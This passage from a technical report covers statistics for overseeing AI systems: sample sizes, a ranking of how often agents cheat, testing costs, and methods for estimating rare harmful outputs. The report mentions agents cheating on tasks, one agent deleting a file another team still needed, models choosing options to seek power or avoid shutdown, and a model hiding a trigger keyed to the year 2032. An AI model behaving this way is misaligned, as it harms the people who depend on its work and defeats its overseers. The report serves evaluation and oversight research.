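with q chosen to make that largest value as small as possible. V is zero if all settings have the same inputs with the same probabilities, and m − 1 if they share none. If each setting draws evenly on half of a common pool of questions, V is at most 1, however many settings there are.

In that last case no weight exceeds 2, so the overseer can skip the blocks and use plain averages. Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 5,350 observations for the 20 settings, a fifth of the original total. For 200 settings it gives about 7,190, compared with 359,000 for separate tests.

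The slow growth with m is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues construct m overlapping settings and m versions of a system, chosen so that accurate estimates for all the settings would reveal which version the overseer has. Each observation gives on the order of ε² information about the version, so the overseer needs on the order of log(m)/ε² observations. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable, but only for methods whose common source does not make any setting's inputs extremely rare.

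The method's main practical difficulty is finding the weights. Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows every setting's distribution, but nobody knows how likely a particular message is in legal work compared with medical work. An overseer can instead sort inputs into types and estimate how common each type is in each setting. The resulting failure-rate estimates are right only if inputs of the same type fail equally often in every setting.

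### A ranking built on 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a large set of safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent, its GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 per cent.

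Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal also reports that each variant was run five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs per model and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Sol's score is not a multiple of 0.8, so some scenarios probably had more than one variant.

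The effective sample size matters more than the number of runs. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which is about the width that 140 independent runs would give. Runs of 25 scenarios can provide as much information as 140 independent runs only if ρ is below about 0.18. If ρ is higher, the interval can describe only further runs of the same 25 scenarios, but a company deciding whether to use the model needs to know how it behaves in new ones. If cheating depended entirely on the scenario, even a test in which the model never cheated could certify only that it cheats in less than 11 per cent of similar scenarios.

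The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the lowest-ranked model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, is far too large to be chance. The gap between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent is less certain. One instance of cheating in 125 independent runs, or 0.8 per cent, would give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.4 per cent, which includes 4.1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size, an overseer would need about 340 independent runs of each model, or fewer if the two tend to cheat in the same scenarios.

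The average also weights each scenario equally, which is unlikely to match any company's use. According to Faisal, the published data include results for each environment, so a company can weight them by how often its own agents do each kind of work.

### What a test costs

The main costs are running the system, judging the outputs and creating the tasks. The estimates below assume model prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

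A short chat answer, with 500 tokens read and 500 written, then costs 1.5 cents. Having a second model judge the answer adds 1 cent. That model wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of outputs, and human review of those at $2 each adds another cent per answer on average, bringing the total to 3.5 cents per observation.

Agents cost more because they reread their growing record of the task at every step. Suppose an agent reads 5 million tokens in a run at a tenth of the normal price, a common discount for repeated text, and writes 100,000 tokens. The run costs $5, and a judge model might add $1. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 3,200 hours of specialist work would cost upwards of a million dollars, or about $300 an hour. If 2 per cent of runs need 20 minutes of a specialist's time at that rate, review adds an average of $2 per run, for a total of $8.

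The last assumptions are that a new chat prompt costs $5 and that a new agent scenario takes ten hours of a specialist's time, which costs $3,000. The table shows the cost of ruling out a given failure rate with 95 per cent confidence if every task is different, the test finds no failures and the judge misses none.

| Rate to rule out | Chat, prompts from logs | Chat, new prompts | Agent, tasks from logs | Agent, new scenarios |
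|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 | $1,500 | $2,400 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $105 | $15,000 | $24,000 | $9 million |
| 1 in a million | $105,000 | $15 million | $24 million | $9 billion |

When tasks are new, nearly all the money goes on creating them. Repeated runs can reduce the cost if the overseer has good reason to believe that ρ is low. At a ρ of 0.3, the best plan runs each new agent scenario about 30 times. With that many runs, 97 scenarios are equivalent to 300 independent observations, and the total cost is about $314,000 instead of $900,000.

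Testing a model on long tasks is especially expensive. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Testing a model's limits requires tasks longer than its horizon, and people have to do those tasks to establish how long they take. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take an estimated 3,200 hours and cost a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. Fifty independent tasks would measure a success rate near one half only to within 14 percentage points, and halving that margin would take 200 tasks.

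*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and had often guessed how long people would take on the long ones.

Running the models more often would not remove errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the uncertainty in these times widened the intervals by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

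The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain.

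## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in the test

Few overseers can collect the about 3 million failure-free observations needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. With n observations, a behaviour much rarer than 1/n will probably not appear. Large simulations have the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution once behaviours become rare enough.

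Four methods can estimate or bound the rate of a behaviour too rare to appear in the test, and three of them rely on an assumption in place of the missing observations. Extrapolation assumes that a trend among the riskiest test inputs continues beyond the test. Importance sampling uses a second model that misbehaves more often, and assumes that it misbehaves in much the same ways as the model being tested. Estimation from the weights assumes that a calculation can capture how the network works. Tree search adds up the probabilities of the harmful outputs it has found. It assumes nothing about the outputs it has not found, so it can give only a lower limit.

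### Extending a trend from the riskiest queries

A query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Its *elicitation probability* is the chance that this one fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour each time the system answers it. Elicitation probabilities vary enormously between queries, and a deployment with many queries will probably include some that are riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest values grow with the number of queries in a fairly regular way. Their method has four steps:

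1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to an *elicitation score*, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

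Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, the riskiest of 100,000 once in 60, and the riskiest of a million once in 15.

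Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from the line. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, which is one in 15 for the million queries in the example. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is about one query in 2.4 billion. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad output when the system answers each query once:

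1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the million queries, this is about 73 per cent, although any single query is unlikely to produce the behaviour more than occasionally. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would have missed the behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. They base this choice on an analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

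To test their forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and versions of them without safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates because they give false reassurance. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

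The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the remaining 28 per cent were typically off by a factor of at least 2,500. Larger tests reduced the error. At a deployment size of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 19 with 1,000. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were better, off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, while the bell-curve method was off by a factor of at least 2,000. Both methods used the same data, so the difference came entirely from their assumptions about the tail.

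Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence per topic. The overseer can calculate that probability from the token probabilities in a single pass, but a model can give the same information with many other wordings. For a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would elicit the keyword more than half the time. However, sampling takes a lot of computation, and 100 answers cannot reliably reveal an elicitation probability much below 1 per cent.

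The method also worked for queries that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for various roles, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

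All these forecasts require test queries drawn from the same source as later use. This condition fails when attackers change their approach after a failed attempt, or when customers find new uses for a model. Even when the source is the same, ten points may not reveal a separate, rarer group of riskier queries. Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to 900 times the size of the test set, and forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further. They also found in a related experiment that forecasts tended to be too high, increasingly so at longer range.

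A developer might also train a system so that its rare behaviours are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) does this with agents that are not language models. Its training method repeatedly splits the tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment, so that the agent learns to fail in ways that can be predicted from the small set.

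### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Extrapolation needs an accurate elicitation probability for each query, and it can't be estimated well from only a few answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 openly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each, always choosing the highest-scoring token, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1, 74.0 per cent got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

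Even a judge that wrongly flags an average of only one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 such answers. The judge in this experiment cannot have had that error rate on every request to Olmo-3-7B, or it would have flagged answers to far more than 17.9 per cent of them. It may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating over 3 million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with *importance sampling*, an established technique for rare events. They alter the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration.

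For a fixed request, let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is the sum of P(x) over all harmful answers, and multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model. An overseer can therefore sample k answers x₁, …, xₖ from that model and estimate p by

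p̂ = (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

A harmful answer that the altered model gives a thousand times as often as the original counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, provided the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Its variance is

(1/k) · (Σ P(x)² h(x)/Q(x) − p²)

The variance would be zero if the altered model gave only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every answer would then have a weight of exactly p. Nobody can build that model without already knowing the answer, but the formula shows what to aim for. If q is the share of the altered model's answers that are harmful, and D measures how differently the two models distribute their harmful answers (0 if there is no difference), dividing the variance by p² gives

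((1 + D)/q − 1) / k

Plain sampling is the case where q = p and D = 0. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, plain sampling takes about a million answers to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. The same precision would take 100 answers from an altered model that gave harmful answers half the time, in the same proportions relative to one another as in the original model.

Angell and colleagues report a much smaller saving, of 10 to 20 times. Alterations that make harm more common also tend to change what the harmful answers look like, which increases D. The weights multiply over the length of an answer, so if the two models' probabilities differ by 5 per cent at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 17,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the altered model with the original and use a tenth of the requests to find the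 best blend. They say that 500 answers are enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. If the saving at that rate is 20 times, the standard error is about as large as the rate itself, so the overseer learns little more than the rate's order of magnitude.

An estimate that is right on average can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers, with two kinds of failure equally common. The altered model produces the first kind in half its answers, but the second in only one answer in 100,000. In 99.5 per cent of tests with 500 answers, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 0.5 per cent, one answer with a large weight raises the estimate to about a hundred times the true rate. An overseer who runs the test once will probably get the low estimate, with no sign that it leaves out a kind of failure.

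Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Their published comparison therefore provides little evidence of how common this is for failures much rarer than one in 10,000.

They also found that rewording a request often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. Another model had rewritten 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. In a sample of 100 requests, with 100 tries at each wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the originals and 61 per cent of the worst rewrites. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer users who word the same request differently.

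Angell and colleagues tried to cover many wordings by using their estimates for 30 per cent of the rewrites to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the method predicted well. But they split the rewrites at random, so rewrites of the same request were probably on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could also replace the single harmful sentence in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

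In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri try to get around the mismatch between the two models. They measure how often a series of models between the original and a less safe version comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend from the models that often comply to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and did better than importance sampling. The task was to separate requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. A method can do this well and still get the compliance rates wrong. The trend is also only an observed regularity, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold elsewhere.

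*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses techniques from statistical physics to guide sampling towards unusual outputs, and does not use a second model. Its experiments measured how readable a small story-writing model's text was, so they do not show how well the approach finds safety failures.

### Adding up the harmful outputs

Importance sampling always leaves some uncertainty, but an overseer can find a lower limit on the failure rate that has none. A model's possible outputs form a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of the output at its end. If an overseer finds some harmful outputs and adds up their probabilities, the total cannot exceed the true failure rate, because the true rate also includes any harmful outputs not yet found.

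Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for one prompt at a time. At each step, their program extends the most promising partial output, based on its probability and how closely the model's internal activations resemble those that accompany harmful text. When the judge classifies a partial output as harmful, the program adds its probability to the total and stops extending it. This relies on the rule that a harmful output stays harmful whatever follows. If the search is poorly guided, the total will be smaller, but it will still be a valid lower bound on the probability of an output the judge would classify as harmful.

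With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the program found that Llama 3.2 3B, at temperature 1, would give a harmful answer to a request about explosives at least 4.25 times in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget produced no harmful answers, so its 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2 per cent. For a similar request to Phi-4, the program's lower limit was 2 in 100 trillion, and the interval from plain sampling ran from 0 to 26.4 per cent. Each experiment, with several settings, took about an hour on one H100 AI processor.

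The result for Phi-4 would be misleading as evidence of safety. The lower limit is 2 in 100 trillion, but the true failure rate could still be one in 100 if the search missed the common harmful outputs. To show safety, the overseer would need an upper limit, which they can get from the tree only by subtracting the total probability of all the complete outputs found to be harmless from 1. In the earlier example of a 50-token output, the most likely version accounts for only 0.5 per cent of the probability, so finding it harmless leaves an upper limit of 99.5 per cent. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the overseer would have to check outputs that account for 99.9999 per cent of the probability.

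The lower limit is certain only if the judge classifies outputs correctly. In three of the experiments, the judge was a list of three words, and an output counted as harmful if it contained any of them. A refusal containing one of the words would also have counted. The search returns every output it counted, so an overseer can catch such mistakes by reading them. Nazeri and colleagues suggest that developers could also use these outputs to retrain the model.

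### Calculating the rate from the weights

Every method so far requires someone to find an example of the behaviour, in the model itself or in a relative of it. Sometimes finding one is infeasible even though the rate is easy to estimate. SHA-256, a function used in cryptography, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a program misbehaves only when the first 100 of those bits are zero. Nobody knows how to find such an input much faster than by guessing, but anyone who reads the program can estimate the failure rate as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

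The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to do the same for neural networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the programme (Hilton, 2025), gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Examining the model's internals might reveal this change in behaviour even if testing it before then does not.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started with the much simpler task of estimating how often a transformer gives a particular token the highest score. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were drawn from a precisely specified distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. One approach, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that produce the token. The other uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes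 internally on the way to an output. Its main version splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different inputs. A thousand activations yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the originals did.

Importance sampling gave the better results, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticises how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu found that, without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that produced them. The recombination method tended to overestimate because it treats the two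 parts of an activation as independent when they are not.

Parulekar and Liu's method divides the rare event into easier stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, varies them, keeps the closest again, and so on, then multiplies together the fractions kept at each stage. For example, six stages with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. If underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in an audit for catastrophic risks, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

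All these methods begin with samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Center (2026), presents a method that uses none. They studied simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method describes the activations in a layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes this description, until it reaches the output.

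One test used a network with 256 units per layer and counted any output above a threshold as a failure. For the same amount of computation, plain sampling could have run 5,695 inputs. If the probability of failure is below one in 5,695, sampling that many inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero. For probabilities a hundred times lower than that, the calculation was typically off by less than 30 per cent, whereas sampling would be off by about ten times the true value.

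A deployed language model differs from these networks in almost every relevant way. The networks had about 300,000 random weights, whereas a language model has billions, and training gives them a structure that the calculation would have to take into account. The networks' inputs followed a bell curve, but no formula describes what users type. The method also worked less well in deeper networks. With two hidden layers it was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, but with eight its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

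The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, describes how the Center hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. The Center would record structure as training adds it to the weights, use that record to improve the estimate, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The author says that the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure and has spent very little time on real-world inputs. The plan needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the Center has also largely set aside. An overseer of a deployed model cannot yet use this method.

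### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost in published tests | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or repeated outputs | One pass per query with token probabilities, at least 100 outputs per query without | More often too high, but too low if the test lacks the riskiest kinds of query |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | 500 to 1,000 outputs per query, plus the search for a suitable altered model | Right on average, but usually too low if the altered model misses a kind of failure |
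| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Weights to guide the search, token probabilities for the limit itself | About an hour on one H100 per prompt | Always too low, possibly by many orders of magnitude |
| Estimation from the weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) | Weights and an exact description of the inputs | As much computation as about 5,700 samples, for a small random network | Not established for trained networks |

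An outside auditor who can only send queries and read answers is largely limited to extrapolation, and has to sample repeatedly if token probabilities are unavailable. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* proposes another method for this situation, RARETRAP, which estimates how likely prompts are to cause a behaviour and describes the kinds of prompt that cause the most severe cases.

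A developer has more options and can combine them. Importance sampling and tree search each deal with one fixed prompt, so neither gives a failure rate for a whole deployment. Extrapolation covers a population of queries but needs a good estimate for each one, which importance sampling can supply with less computation than repeated sampling. If tree search then finds that the failure rate for some common prompt has a lower limit above the tolerated rate, the developer knows the model fails the requirement for that prompt, regardless of the forecast.

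Importance sampling makes careful judging affordable, though it does not correct a judge's errors. At $2 per answer, having people read 500 answers for a single query would cost $1,000, while reading the 10,000 that plain sampling might need would cost $20,000.

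## Learning the whole output distribution

The methods for estimating a failure rate all require the overseer to name a behaviour before testing for it. Learning the system's whole output distribution avoids this, but it takes far more observations, and the number depends mainly on k, the number of possible outputs. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, proves that learning a distribution to within a total variation distance of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² observations. When k is much larger than ln(1/δ), this is on the order of k/ε².

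### The error of observed frequencies

The simplest method is to run the system n times on one input and use each output's share of the runs as the estimate of its probability. Three steps bound the error:

1. An output with probability P(x) behaves like a coin that lands heads with that probability. The variance of its observed share is P(x)(1 − P(x))/n, so the average error in the share is at most √(P(x)/n).
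2. Total variation distance is half the sum of the errors over all outputs. On average it is therefore at most ½ Σ √(P(x)/n).
3. The probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of their square roots is largest when all of them equal 1/k. That sum is k × √(1/k), or √k.

The average distance between the observed frequencies and the true distribution is therefore at most

½√(k/n)

Setting this equal to ε gives n = k/(4ε²). With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 3.2 million observations for the next token after one fixed prompt. For the next two tokens, k is 128,256² and the count rises to about 4 × 10¹¹.

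The distance for a particular sample could be larger than the average, but probably not by much. Changing one observation moves the distance by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that it is far from its average. With 3.2 million observations, the chance that the distance exceeds 0.101 is below 5 per cent.

No method can improve on the order of k/ε² observations. The proof starts with k equally likely outputs, divided into pairs. In each pair, one probability is raised by a fraction γ and the other is lowered by the same amount, but the learner isn't told which. A learner who gets the direction wrong in half the pairs is γ/2 from the true distribution. Finding the direction in one pair is like finding which way a coin is biased, and takes on the order of 1/γ² observations of that pair. Only about 2n/k of the n observations fall in each pair, and they carry no information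 about the other pairs. The learner therefore needs on the order of k/γ² observations, and setting γ to a few times ε gives the result.

Canonne also gives a proof that uses Hoeffding's inequality. Any set of outputs is an event whose rate the overseer might want to know, and k outputs form 2ᵏ sets. For each set, the chance that the observed share exceeds the true probability by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), so the chance that this happens for at least one set is at most 2ᵏ times as large. Solving for n gives

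n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

This is about 4.4 million observations for one token at 95 per cent confidence. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. An overseer who lists a million behaviours before looking at any output can estimate all their rates to within 0.1, with the same confidence, from about 880 observations, compared with 185 for a single behaviour. Most of the 4.4 million observations are needed to let the overseer choose the behaviour after seeing the output.

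Another of Canonne's results shows that estimating the probability of every output to within 0.1 needs only 738 observations at 95 per cent confidence, however many outputs there are. Learning the whole distribution takes more observations because tiny errors across many outputs add up. Checking whether two systems have the same distribution takes far fewer observations than learning either one.

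### The probability that the next output is new

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all outputs an overseer has not yet seen, which is the chance that the next output will be new. The usual estimate is the number of outputs seen exactly once, divided by the total number sampled. If 900 of 1,000 replies occurred exactly once, the next reply has about a 0.9 probability of being new. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

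Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, mention a simple way to understand the estimate. If we set aside one of the 1,000 replies at random, it would be new to someone who had seen the other 999 only if it occurred exactly once in the full sample, which is true of 900 of the 1,000 replies.

The Good-Turing estimate needs no assumption about the number of possible outputs. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that its mean squared error from n observations is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution, so with 1,000 observations it is typically off by no more than 0.025. Guarantees at a stated confidence level are looser. For the same sample, a formula that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) credits to McAllester and Ortiz gives an error bound of 0.16 at 95 per cent confidence.

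The estimate also shows roughly how far, at minimum, the observed frequencies are from the true distribution. They give unseen outputs a probability of zero, so this distance is at least the missing mass. With 900 replies that occurred once, the distance is about 0.9 or more, and the overseer has learned hardly any of the distribution.

Long outputs almost never repeat, so the estimate for them is nearly always close to 1. It becomes more useful when a judge sorts outputs into types. Suppose an overseer sorts 1,000 agent runs by which tools the agent called and in what order, and 12 of the sequences occurred only once. The probability that the next run follows a new sequence is then about 0.012. The same method works for inputs, such as kinds of user request that the tests have not covered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to situations that occurred in the data, but too few times to support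 a reliable prediction.

### When there is no limit on the number of outputs

The k/ε² count can't be used if k is infinite or unknown. For any number of observations n, a system could have 1,000n equally likely outputs. Nearly every observation would then be new, and the observed frequencies would be almost as far from the true probabilities as possible. So no fixed number of observations can guarantee a given accuracy for every distribution.

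Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, offer a bound that the overseer computes after sampling. Let c(x) be the number of times that output x occurred. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the observed frequencies and the true distribution is at most

(1/n) Σ √c(x) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Suppose 10,000 agent runs fall into 20 types, with 500 runs of each. The square roots of these counts sum to 447, so the first term is 0.045. At 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 0.041. The overseer therefore knows the distribution over types to within 0.09, without assuming that only 20 types exist.

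Suppose the 1,000 replies include 900 that occurred once and 50 that occurred twice. The first term is then 0.97 and the whole bound is 1.10. No distance can exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, which is the right result for such a sample. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other estimate with a bound of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor. However, an overseer can't use the formula to decide in advance how many observations to collect, because the bound depends on the outputs the system produces.

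### Choosing among candidate systems

An overseer who knows something about how a system's outputs arise can learn their distribution from far fewer observations, but only with a method that uses that knowledge. In *How Does Independence Help Generalization?*, Lin (2022) considers sequences in which each position is independent of the others. Counting how often each whole sequence occurs still takes on the order of k^L/ε² observations for sequences of L tokens with k possible values each, or about 10²⁵⁷ for 50 tokens at an ε of 0.1. Estimating the frequencies at each position separately and multiplying them takes on the order of Lk/ε², or about 640 million. This particular shortcut does not work for a language model, because the words in a text depend on one another.

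A list of candidates is a more general kind of knowledge. Suppose the overseer believes that the system's distribution is equal or close to one of M known distributions. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2020), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, describe a result by Yatracos, whose method chooses among them with on the order of ln(M)/ε² observations, however many outputs are possible:

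1. For each pair of candidates A and B, collect the outputs to which A gives more probability than B does. The event for that pair is that the system produces one of these outputs.
2. Measure how often each event occurs in the observations.
3. For each candidate, find the largest gap between the probability it gives to any event and the observed share. Choose the candidate for which this gap is smallest.

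There are fewer than M² events, and the candidates determine all of them before the test begins. As with a list of named behaviours, the number of observations the overseer needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. If the best candidate is at a distance d from the true distribution, the method finds one within 3d + ε. Bousquet and colleagues show that combining candidates can reduce 3d to 2d, but their methods need more observations.

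A neural network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits to write down, so an overseer who knows its design but not its weights has 2¹²⁸ ᵇⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ candidates. The natural logarithm of that number is about 9 × 10¹⁰. At an ε of 0.1, roughly 10¹³ observations, up to a constant factor, are enough to learn the network's distribution over inputs and outputs together. That is far fewer than 10²⁵⁷, but at 1.5 cents for a short chat answer, they would cost about $150 billion, which is out of reach.

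The greater obstacle is computation. The method compares every pair of candidates, and nobody knows a feasible computation guaranteed to find the right one. Bousquet and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside and study only what can be learned from the observations. Developers train small models to imitate the outputs of larger ones, a practice called distillation, but they have no guarantee that the training finds the best imitation.

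The count falls if the overseer already knows most of the system. If the overseer has the original model and knows that a developer changed it only by adding 10 million 16-bit parameters, the number of observations needed is on the order of 10¹⁰ instead of 10¹³. The count depends on how many bits it takes to pick out the system from the alternatives. The same quantity limits the total error of certain predictors that don't need i.i.d. data.

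### Learning from chosen prefixes

Some distributions are apparently impossible to learn in practice from passive observation, even when the observations contain enough information to identify them. Suppose a system writes 1,000 random bits and then a final bit, which should be 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The system gets the final bit wrong one time in ten. A few thousand outputs contain enough information to identify the secret positions. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of positions, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can find the right one from such data. This is called the problem of noisy parities.

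Finding the secret set becomes easy if the overseer can write the first part of the output and let the system continue. The overseer writes 1,000 bits, all 0 except for a 1 at one position, and the system adds the last bit. If the position is in the secret set, the last bit will usually be 1. Fifteen tries at each position, or 15,000 in all, reveal the whole set with a probability of about 97 per cent.

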